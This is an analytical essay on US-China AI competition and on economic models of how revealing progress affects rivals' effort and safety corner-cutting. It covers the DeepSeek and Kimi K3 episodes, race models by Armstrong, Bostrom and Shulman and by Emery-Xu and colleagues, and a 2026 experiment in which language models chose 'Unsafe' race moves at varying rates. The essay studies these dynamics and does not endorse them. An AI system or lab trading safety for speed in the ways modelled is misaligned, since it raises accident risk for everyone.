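People who followed Chinese AI closely already knew that DeepSeek was good, but most investors did not. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17% on Monday 27 January, a week after the release and just after DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. Investors feared that if a good model cost so little, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

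The number behind that fear was $5.6 million, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier in its technical report on V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded staff costs, failed attempts and the purchase of DeepSeek's chips, and it was for V3, not R1. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the additional cost of training R1 at $294,000.

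Critics compared this figure with much larger ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both numbers can be right, since the first covers a single training run and the second covers the equipment a company needs to do its research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued at the time that V3 was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in training costs. His company sold a competing model and favoured limits on chip exports to China, but training costs had in fact been falling steadily.

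Investors overestimated DeepSeek without the company having to bluff as Khrushchev did. They compared the cost of one training run with American companies' whole budgets, and DeepSeek had little reason to correct them.

#### What changed afterwards

R1 did influence OpenAI. On the day of the market fall, Sam Altman wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. It is unclear which releases he meant. OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, but he had already said on 17 January that it would come in about two weeks.

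Other changes are easier to attribute to R1. Altman credited it when he promised to show users more of his models' reasoning, which OpenAI did in February. He also said the company had been on the wrong side of history over open models, and in August it released two models with open weights. The evidence is therefore clearest that R1 made OpenAI more open, though it may also have made the company faster.

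In early February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion, mostly on data centres and other equipment. They had probably settled most of those budgets before the release, so the plans show only that R1 did not lead them to cut spending.

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. He had revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, and David Sacks, his AI adviser, said afterwards that R1 proved Trump right to do so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sacks's complaint that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies". R1 gave the administration a new argument for the repeal but cannot have caused it, since the Republican Party had already promised it in its July 2024 platform.

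Chip policy did not follow a clear line either. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and issued another broad rule a week before R1. In April 2025, Trump's officials began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. They dropped the newer Biden rule in May and agreed to grant the H20 licences in July. The government tightened and then loosened its H20 controls within three months, which suggests that R1 had not shown Washington what to do about chips.

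### Kimi K3

Moonshot caused a similar stir in July 2026 with Kimi K3. It led one ranking of models for designing the visible parts of websites and apps, and cost half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*). Moonshot unveiled it shortly before President Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, which O'Brien thought was probably no coincidence. Moonshot did not confirm that the timing was deliberate, but the case for it is stronger than it was for R1, because a Chinese company had an obvious reason to want its model in the news while Xi was speaking about AI.

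In the same report, technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one over DeepSeek. But by then Chinese models had been improving in public for 18 months, so K3 should have surprised people less. K3 was also a stronger result than R1 in one respect, since DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that it rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the most advanced models then available, on key tests.

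The official American response was more hostile. In 2025 Trump had urged American companies to compete harder, but in July 2026 he threatened to block access to Chinese models, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. Both were reacting partly to claims that Chinese labs had copied American models through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Beijing called the claims baseless and the threats "technological bullying".

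Here too, the complaints came before the reveal. Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company of distilling Claude in February, and the White House had complained in April of copying on an "industrial scale". K3 probably gave officials a reason to act on a grievance they already had. How much copying helped is still disputed. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3 owed a great deal to Moonshot's talent and resources. Anthropic says distillation lets competitors gain powerful capabilities much faster and more cheaply than they could on their own. If Anthropic is right, a strong model built this way is weaker evidence of what its maker could do alone.

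### Who says "Sputnik moment"

The day before Nvidia's fall, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". People who use the phrase usually mean that a rival's success has exposed complacency and that the country must respond with a national effort. They rarely mention that after Sputnik launched, Americans overestimated Soviet missiles for about four years.

Andreessen had a financial interest in the response. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, and in 2024 it paid for a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. According to Transformer, which describes many similar cases, the campaign warned that the bill would let China take the lead in AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese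 ones. Palantir and Scale AI warned of China's progress while winning large Pentagon contracts. Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

These examples show who gained from the story, but not whether they believed it or whether it was false. Transformer accepts that some people promoting it are sincere. The publication discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic and also funded research groups that helped shape Biden's limits on chip exports. Anthropic also cites a race with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia cites it to argue for selling more chips. Because the same alarm can support opposite policies, a company's warning about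 China is weak evidence of how strong China is.

Transformer's stronger evidence comes from China, where the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan mentions AGI only cautiously. A government could hide its real aims, as Stalin did when he talked to Harriman, but a state race to AGI would need a great deal of computing power in one place, and Beijing had made no concerted move to gather it. However, the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have said openly that they want to build AGI, and K3 shows that Chinese companies can come close to the leading American models without a state crash programme. Their progress is better evidence of a race between companies than of one between governments.

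Talk of an AI race may help to create one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this wording made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

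## When news of progress discourages a rival and when it spurs one

After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. A weaker company might have stopped trying to compete. Economic models of research races allow for both reactions. A rival's reaction depends mostly on how far behind it thinks it is and whether it already believed the goal was achievable.

### Leads within reach and out of reach

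Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. One reveals its progress, and its rival can spend 10 to accelerate. If the rival can still close the gap by working harder, accelerating adds 25 percentage points to its chance of winning. That is worth 25, a net gain of 15 after the 10 it spends. If the lead is out of reach, accelerating adds only 4 points, a net loss of 6.

The rival often has to guess which kind of lead it faces. With these numbers, accelerating is worthwhile if the rival thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that the lead is contestable, because a gain of 15 can outweigh a loss of 6 even when the loss is more likely. A reveal therefore has to be very convincing to deter the rival. Deterrence also gets harder as the prize grows. If the prize were worth 300, the extra 4 points would be worth 12, and the rival would accelerate even against a lead it would probably never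 close.

The same distinction matters in Ding's model of safety warnings, which assumes the lead can be overcome. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, news of progress would discourage the rival, giving advanced labs a reason to speak up instead of keeping quiet.

### A race with two breakthroughs

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms competing for a patent. The first to make two breakthroughs takes the whole prize. Each firm chooses how hard to work at every moment. More effort brings breakthroughs sooner, but doubling it quadruples the cost.

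Kocourek first solved the race for firms that can see each other's progress. If neither firm discounts future rewards, the equations give the effort levels below, scaled so that effort at the start of the race is 100.

| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 100 | 70 |
| Firm has one breakthrough | 106 | 186 |

A firm with no breakthrough works less once its rival has one, because it now has to succeed twice before the rival succeeds once. A firm that already has a breakthrough works much harder when its rival gets one too, because either firm could then win everything with its next success.

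In the more realistic version, each firm sees only its own progress. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing how, for example by publishing a video of a working prototype, but it cannot prove that it hasn't made one. As time passes without a winner, each firm becomes more convinced that the other has made its first breakthrough. A firm that hasn't made its own gradually slows down, while a firm that has made one speeds up.

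Revealing a breakthrough helps a firm if its rival has none, because the discouraged rival reduces its effort. If the rival has one too, the reveal makes it work harder. As a rough guide, the table shows the rival's effort falling by 30 in the first case and rising by 80 in the second. On those figures, revealing lowers the rival's expected effort only if there is at least a 73% chance that the rival has no breakthrough. The true threshold would differ, since the rival may already suspect that the firm has a breakthrough and may make its own later.

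A second disadvantage of revealing progress is that the rival then knows where the first firm stands, while the first firm still has to guess about the rival. If both are one step from the patent, the better-informed rival works harder and has better prospects than the first firm.

This is why, in Kocourek's model, a firm reveals a breakthrough only if its rival has not already done so. Once one firm has revealed, the other keeps its own breakthrough secret for the rest of the race, because proving that it has caught up would only make the first firm work harder.

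When breakthroughs take a long time, firms reveal them, because a rival without one will probably stay without one for a while and so remain discouraged. When research is easy, the rival will soon catch up, so no firm reveals. At moderate difficulty, a successful firm is inclined to reveal but would prefer the other to go first, so each holds out for an unpredictable time. Kocourek found these patterns by solving the model numerically. At every level of difficulty, the firms' expected profits were higher when they could choose whether to reveal than when they had to reveal or could not. This result concerns only profits, because the model leaves out any public benefit from disclosure.

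Kao (2025) found that drug companies became 13% less likely to report the results of their own clinical trials when regulators approved a competitor's drug, which loosely fits the prediction about silence. But an approval is a finished success, whereas Kocourek's reveals come halfway through the race. Some of these companies may also have not reported results because they had lost interest in the project.

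### Proof that something can be done

Both of Kocourek's firms know from the start that the breakthroughs are possible. In real research, a competitor's success may be the first good evidence that an approach works, and that encouragement can outweigh the discouragement of falling behind.

In the earlier example, the prize is 100 and accelerating costs 10. Suppose the rival thinks there is only a 30% chance that the approach works. While the labs are level, accelerating would add 25 points if the approach works, so on average it adds 7.5, and the rival does not accelerate. Then the other lab shows that the approach works. The rival is now a step behind, so accelerating adds only 15 points, but that gain is certain. The rival accelerates and gains 5 after the cost, even though the news was bad for its position. For a rival that had put the odds at 80%, the same news would have lowered the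 expected benefit of accelerating from 20 points to 15. With these numbers, the news strengthens the incentive to accelerate only for rivals that had put the odds below 60%.

*Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, studies the same tension from the point of view of someone running a competition. Contestants learn from each other's progress whether the goal is feasible, but that information can also make those who are behind try less. According to Ding, *Strategic Disclosure in R&D Races*, a 2026 working paper by Shao, Wu and Zhang, deals with milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the lead has widened. Firms disclose such milestones when doing so would deter rivals more than encourage them. If so, voluntary announcements are a misleading sample of reveals, and leaks and compulsory disclosures would spur rivals more often because they include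 successes that firms would have preferred to hide.

In the model in *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), neither firm is sure that the project is feasible, and a firm announces first-stage success if it comes early but suppresses it if it comes late. One plausible reason is that a rival that has long searched without success may be about to give up, and an announcement would encourage it to continue. Song and Zhao (2021), in *Dynamic R&D competition under uncertainty and strategic disclosure*, found a similar pattern in a race where firms do not know how hard the first stage is and earn a reward for declaring success. Firms disclose early on, withhold later, and eventually quit.

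Drug companies are more likely to drop a project when a competitor abandons a similar one, according to research by Krieger cited in *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025).

The Navier–Stokes rumour spurred OpenAI on because it made success look possible, and because OpenAI apparently valued demonstrating its model more than being first to a proof. This reaction is hard to explain without the feasibility effect, since in a winner-takes-all race, news that somebody had already solved two Millennium Prize problems should have discouraged further work on them.

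### How companies have reacted

The best evidence on both reactions comes from the drug industry, where researchers can follow individual projects. In *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, Zhang (2024) found that when a company disclosed that it had started an early-phase trial in a field of medicine, its competitors invested less in that field if the company was strong and more if it was weak.

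Both results fit the models, in which a strong company's lead looks hard to close, while a weak company's progress suggests that the project is promising and the company can be beaten. R1 fits the second pattern, since most American investors had not thought of DeepSeek as a leading company, but one case is not enough to test the models.

Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, looked at the decision from the leader's side. American patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, but a company can announce earlier that it has filed one. In their model, a technology leader decides whether to announce its filing, and a follower then decides whether to develop its own version of the technology. The announcement contains no technical details, and only a company that has filed can make it.

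The follower learns that a patent may block its way, which is a reason to stop. It also learns that the leader's research succeeded, which is a reason to go on if the two companies' projects are very similar, because its own success is then more likely. The model therefore predicts that announcements will deter followers whose research differs from the leader's and spur those whose research is similar.

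The announcement also affects how the companies compete to sell their current products. In some industries a firm responds to a stronger competitor by cutting back, which economists call strategic substitutes. In others it responds in kind, for example by matching a price cut, which they call strategic complements. Earlier theory held that firms disclose in the first kind of industry and stay silent in the second. Angenendt and Ganglmair predict exceptions when competition is mild. A leader may announce even under strategic complements if the follower's research differs enough from its own. If the two firms' research is too similar, the leader may stay silent even under strategic substitutes.

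To test the model, they collected press releases in which American firms announced patent applications. They estimated how firms competed in each industry and used the similarity of firms' products as a stand-in for the similarity of their research, though firms with similar products may do quite different research. Announcements were more common in industries with strategic substitutes and in those with less similar products, as the model predicts. This is evidence about when leaders announce, which may reflect a belief that followers will give up, but it does not show that followers did give up.

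### Why firms hold innovations back

A firm may also keep quiet because its invention is not ready. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models firms that make a breakthrough in secret and can then either patent it or keep improving it. Further work makes the invention more valuable, but with diminishing returns. Patenting secures the profits but reveals the technology to future competitors. Firms that may soon leave the field have an extra reason to wait, because after leaving they would gain little from later inventions that build on theirs.

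A firm that waits to patent risks a rival patenting first, and this fear grows with the number of competitors. Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted their model to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s, choosing values for an invention's growth, which they could not observe directly. In the fitted model, the best research period for society was 43% longer than the one firms chose, and the inventions they patented had only 62% of the social value they could have had.

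Weakening patents raised welfare by 46% when it cut the number of firms the industry could support from four to two, but by only 5% when the number of firms was held fixed. Most of the rush therefore came from the number of rivals.

Buckmaster and Alpöge faced a similar choice over their Euler proof. Learning that OpenAI had its own proof did not discourage them from publishing, but it left them less time than they wanted to improve the paper.

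### Which assumptions fit AI developers

In Kocourek's model, firms compete for a patent that shuts the loser out. According to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), firms that lose real patent races do less follow-on research and have to "invent around" the winner. The first company to build a more capable AI model gets no patent that stops others from building one as good. A runner-up can still sell its product, so racing can be worthwhile even with no chance of first place. In the invented example, a rival that accelerated against an unreachable lead lost 6. If accelerating also raised its chance of a second place worth 40 by 20 percentage points, it would gain another 8 and come out ahead by 2.

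Some reasons for publishing exist only where there are patents. A company that trails in a patent race may publish its findings to raise the standard that any later patent has to meet, which lengthens the race and gives it time to catch up. *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000) describes this tactic and reports evidence that IBM used it. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) found that after a 2011 law gave American patents to whoever filed first, companies published more scientific papers in the areas where they lagged, so readers would have been wrong to take those papers as signs of a lead.

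In Kocourek's model, whether a developer reveals progress to discourage rivals depends on how long they would take to catch up. AI breakthroughs are easy by that measure, even though a single training run can cost millions of dollars. GPT-5.5 approached the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic disclosed them, and DeepSeek nearly matched o1 within months. A developer that wanted only to slow its competitors would therefore keep quiet. If Angenendt and Ganglmair are right, the similarity of the leading labs' research is another reason to do so.

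Deterrence is even less likely when there are several rivals. If each of five competitors has a 20% chance of being close enough for a reveal to spur it, and the chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will speed up. Discouraging the others may then do little to help the company that made the reveal.

AI also has no agreed finishing line. Kocourek contrasts the patent race with Johannes Hörner's model, in which the race never ends and a firm earns money for as long as it leads. Competition in such a race is not necessarily fiercest when the firms are level. A company that is behind with this year's model can lead with the next one, so to discourage it, a reveal would have to persuade it that it will stay behind. That is most plausible for small developers, because the next training run could use up all their money, while a large company can afford to keep trying.

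AI companies make many reveals even though these often spur rivals, and one reason is that they need money from investors. *Caught up in the AI rat race* compares how much companies talk about AI investment with how much they invest. Companies whose competitors were making technological advances tended to overstate their investment, especially if the stock market rewarded them for it. The companies studied are not necessarily AI developers, but developers that need billions of dollars have at least as strong a reason to look successful, and they may announce progress even when they know it will make rivals work harder.

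### What a deterred rival would look like

A reveal has deterred an AI rival if the rival had a project under way or a budget set aside, learned of the reveal, and then cancelled or shrank the project because of it. Showing this would require evidence of the rival's plans from before the reveal, such as reserved computing time or an internal launch date. It would also require ruling out other explanations, since companies drop projects when a model disappoints or money runs short. Ding sets a similar standard for claims that a warning made a rival speed up. Researchers should compare the rival's actions with schedules it set before the warning, and should not count steps that only widen defenders' access to a model.

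Ding's paper contains no case of an AI developer that gave up after a competitor's reveal. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because a company that speeds up soon has a product to show, while one that quietly abandons a project has an incentive to call the decision a change of strategy. Emails and computing budgets disclosed in a lawsuit would be more informative than the company's announcements.

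The best-documented reaction by an AI developer is OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. News of progress elsewhere spurred the company, but the accounts leave some doubt about how much changed. Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and that it turned to solutions with an outside force after hearing about the pair's work. In a statement quoted by Willison, he wrote that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt only after hearing of that work. Both can be true if the team had worked on the problem in other ways before it used the new model. The rumour would then have changed the team's tools and perhaps its direction, and brought in much more computing power, but would not have started the project.

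## How knowing a rival's position changes the risks taken

A developer that learns it is behind can spend more money or save time by skipping safety work. Extra spending mostly costs the developer itself, but skipping safety work can cause an accident that harms everyone. Several researchers have modeled whether rivals skip more safety work when they know each other's positions or when they have to guess.

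### A race the strongest team always wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

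In the model, enmity is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds a working AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than a team could gain by skimping on safety.

For two teams at an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

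| µ | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win even if they are careful, so only weak teams take large risks. A weak team can win only if its rival is weak too, which is rare when µ is large. When both capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Two teams are close in capability more often than both are weak, so making capabilities public is more dangerous.

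This finding has an exception when enmity and µ are both low. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share information in that case and to keep it private otherwise. They also thought AI researchers in 2013 barely knew their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. The leading companies now test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison for them is between private and public information.

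### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager kept most of this model but changed the rule that the strongest team always wins. Because research involves luck, a team that is behind may make the crucial discovery first. They write about states competing for a dangerous military technology, but the working-paper version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same model to AI.

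Each of two states has a capability x and chooses a safety level s, so its performance is x − s. Its chance of winning depends on both performances:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) / (e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) + e^(m(x₂ − s₂)))

Decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.25 higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time if m is 4 and 88% of the time if m is 8. If m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever their performance. In the limit of infinite m, the higher-performing state always wins, as in the earlier model. Each state values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η is enmity.

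Suppose the racers are two labs that know each other's capabilities, and η is 1. A lab then gains only if it wins and its AI works, so its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level. Cutting safety slightly makes it win more often but makes each win less likely to end well. These effects balance when

s = 1 / (m × chance of losing),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives a higher number. A lab that will probably lose has less to protect, so it takes more risk.

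If m is 4 and the labs are equally capable, each loses half the time and chooses a safety level of s = 1 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.5. The risk of disaster is 50%. If one lab's capability is about 0.69 higher, it wins 70% of the time and chooses a safety level of about 0.83, while the follower chooses about 0.36. The leader uses most of its advantage for safety, which leaves it a performance lead of only about 0.21. The risk is then 0.7 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 31%.

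With m at 8, equal labs each choose 0.25, and the risk is 75%. The same capability gap would reduce it to about 44%.

### When openness helps

These figures show how risk depends on the gap when both labs can see it. To compare that with secrecy, suppose that each lab is equally likely to be strong or weak, that strong labs are 0.69 more capable than weak ones, and that η is still 1. Solving the model for labs that know only their own strength, and again for labs that know both, gives the following risks of disaster:

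| | m = 2, private | m = 2, public | m = 4, private | m = 4, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong labs | 0% | 0% | 22% | 50% |
| Two weak labs | 14% | 0% | 57% | 50% |
| One of each | 4% | 9% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 5% | 4% | 34% | 40% |

When m is 2, openness reduces the risks that two weak labs take. If their positions are hidden, each fears that the other is strong and cuts corners to keep up. Once they can see that they are equal, neither has enough to gain from taking risks. When m is 4, openness makes the biggest difference to two strong labs. If their positions are hidden, each thinks it has a good chance of facing a weaker rival, so it is fairly careful. Once they can see that they are level, the risk more than doubles. On average, openness is slightly safer in the less decisive race (m = 2) and more dangerous in the more decisive one (m = 4).

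Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same kind of switch with a continuous range of capabilities. With η at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until m reached about 6. Public knowledge still makes rivals that are far apart more cautious and close rivals less cautious, but in a less decisive race close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so their reduced caution does less harm. Weak states that don't know their rivals' capabilities still take risks because they assume they are probably behind.

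The direction of this result is more reliable than the figure of 6. The paper's formula for private knowledge calculates a state's chance of winning from capabilities alone, which leaves out the part of their advantage that strong states spend on safety. Weak states therefore have a better chance than the formula implies and less reason to gamble, so secrecy is probably safer than the paper's figures suggest, and the switch probably comes at a lower m.

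Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Most new AI systems are improved versions of earlier ones, which suggests a high m and a greater danger from openness. But companies that lose the lead can still sell their products, which corresponds to a low η. In the model, a low η makes a race safer whatever the rivals know.

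Labs also act on what they believe m is. If two equal labs believe m is 8 when it is 4, they choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the risk is 75% instead of 50%. A company that presents a reveal as proof that progress is now fast and certain could therefore make a race more dangerous without changing anyone's beliefs about who is ahead.

### The historical examples

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, which they sort by how far apart the rivals were and whether they knew it.

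| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

According to one account of the missile race, the United States built more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965 because it had wrongly believed it was behind. The account suggests that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up, but it continued after the Kennedy administration learned that the country was ahead.

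Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example of rivals who could see that they were close. After Sputnik, Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a note that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races. It also overlapped with the missile race, so whether the late 1950s count as a time of public or private information depends on which race one considers.

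South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race with its neighbours. This is weak evidence about secrecy, because the neighbours might not have raced even if they had known. The treaty case is also weak evidence. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers, but they had other reasons not to race. The treaty gave them access to civilian technology, and breaking out of it risked international retaliation.

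All four cases are better evidence of how hard governments competed than of how much safety they gave up. The Manhattan Project comes closer to the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published much of their work. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and American spending was rising fast. In 1945 the project tested a bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more decisive and more dangerous. However, the scientists had calculated that this was improbable, and the war gave the government other reasons to hurry.

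Their best evidence that it is dangerous not to know a rival's position is a remark by Albert Einstein, which Newsweek published in 1947. He said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In these models, each side chooses its safety level once. Real developers choose again with every new AI system and can respond to what they see. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also choose repeatedly and can respond to each other, and according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. A firm that cannot tell whether its rival has slowed down has less reason to slow down itself. This argument for openness does not arise in models with a single choice, because the firms have no later chance to reward or punish each other.

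Capability in the model is also fixed in advance, so a reveal can change what a rival believes but not what it can do. In practice, a reveal may change both. If it helps a weak lab copy a strong lab's methods, the gap between them shrinks. In the example with m at 4, closing the whole gap of 0.69 would raise the risk from 31% to 50%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops the assumption of fixed capability. Its firms choose their speed at every date, build up capability over time, and see each other's internal progress only after a lag. A reveal in such a race shows choices that a rival made some time ago.

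Even the finding that a wide gap is safer depends on the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others on a race that unfolds over time, which found that a wide gap made the race more dangerous when enmity was high and safer when it was low. In the worked example, the wide gap is safer even though enmity is as high as the model allows. If Stafford and his colleagues are closer to the truth, showing a bitter rival that it is far behind could make it reckless.

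The effect of the gap's size also depends on how dangerous the technology seems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pause. When a catastrophe seems likely enough, pausing is the best choice even for a country that cares only about itself. At intermediate levels of risk, both countries would prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone. The same reveal could then lead to a race or a pause, depending on what the countries believe about the danger and each other's intentions.

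In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the effect of adding teams depends on what they know about each other. With µ at 4 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 23% to 45%, because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind. Under private information, extra teams can make a race safer if µ is large enough, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting the same resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI.

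The loser's safety may matter, since a lab that is behind can also cause an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the risk rose. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. In a summary for non-specialists, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers in such a race should pay more attention to the most capable competitors, for example by giving them safety research.

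In the model, information is public or private from the start, and nobody decides whether to reveal it. In the example with strong and weak labs and m at 4, openness lowers a strong lab's expected payoff from about 0.50 to 0.42 and raises a weak lab's from 0.15 to 0.18, so strong labs would prefer secrecy and weak labs would prefer openness. Even when m is 2 and openness is safer on average, a strong lab does better under secrecy. If openness required every lab's consent, the strongest labs might block it in races where it would reduce the risk.

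### People and language models in a race game

Two experiments in 2026 tested how players behave in a simple AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play in pairs as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

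Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, in a level race, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, as the follower does in the worked example. This second pattern was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

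*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players of the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people varied widely, while each model's choices mostly fell within a narrower range.

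It is unclear how far the models' choices reflect strategy. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. The seven main models did not take this test. Prompts telling five of the seven that they were bold risk-takers, instead of very cautious ones, also raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

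Neither experiment shows whether information makes a race safer, because every player could always see the rival's progress. Fernández Domingos and Han could test this by hiding the rival's progress from half the pairs. They would also have to vary how decisive a lead is, for example by sometimes letting the player who is behind win the prize, because Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that openness will help or harm depending on decisiveness.

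## When to release: first movers, clustered launches and waiting

In most race models, a developer decides directly how much safety work to do. In practice, it often decides by picking a launch date, because an earlier launch leaves less time for testing. Waiting improves the AI model, but launching first brings customers and attention. Economists call this a preemption game, in which both sides would gain from waiting but each is tempted to move just before the other.

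### Launching now or waiting

In a hypothetical example, two firms each have a model they could launch today. The first to launch gets 100 and the second gets 40, or each gets 70 if they launch together. Waiting a month adds 10 to a firm's payoff because its model improves.

| | Rival launches now | Rival waits a month |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches now | 70 | 100 |
| Firm waits a month | 50 | 80 |

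Launching now pays a firm 20 more than waiting, whatever its rival does, so both launch and get 70 each, although they would have got 80 each by waiting together. Better information about each other would not help, since both can already see the whole table. If waiting together paid each firm over 30 more than launching together, it would pay more than the 100 a firm gets by launching alone, and neither would gain by launching while the other waited.

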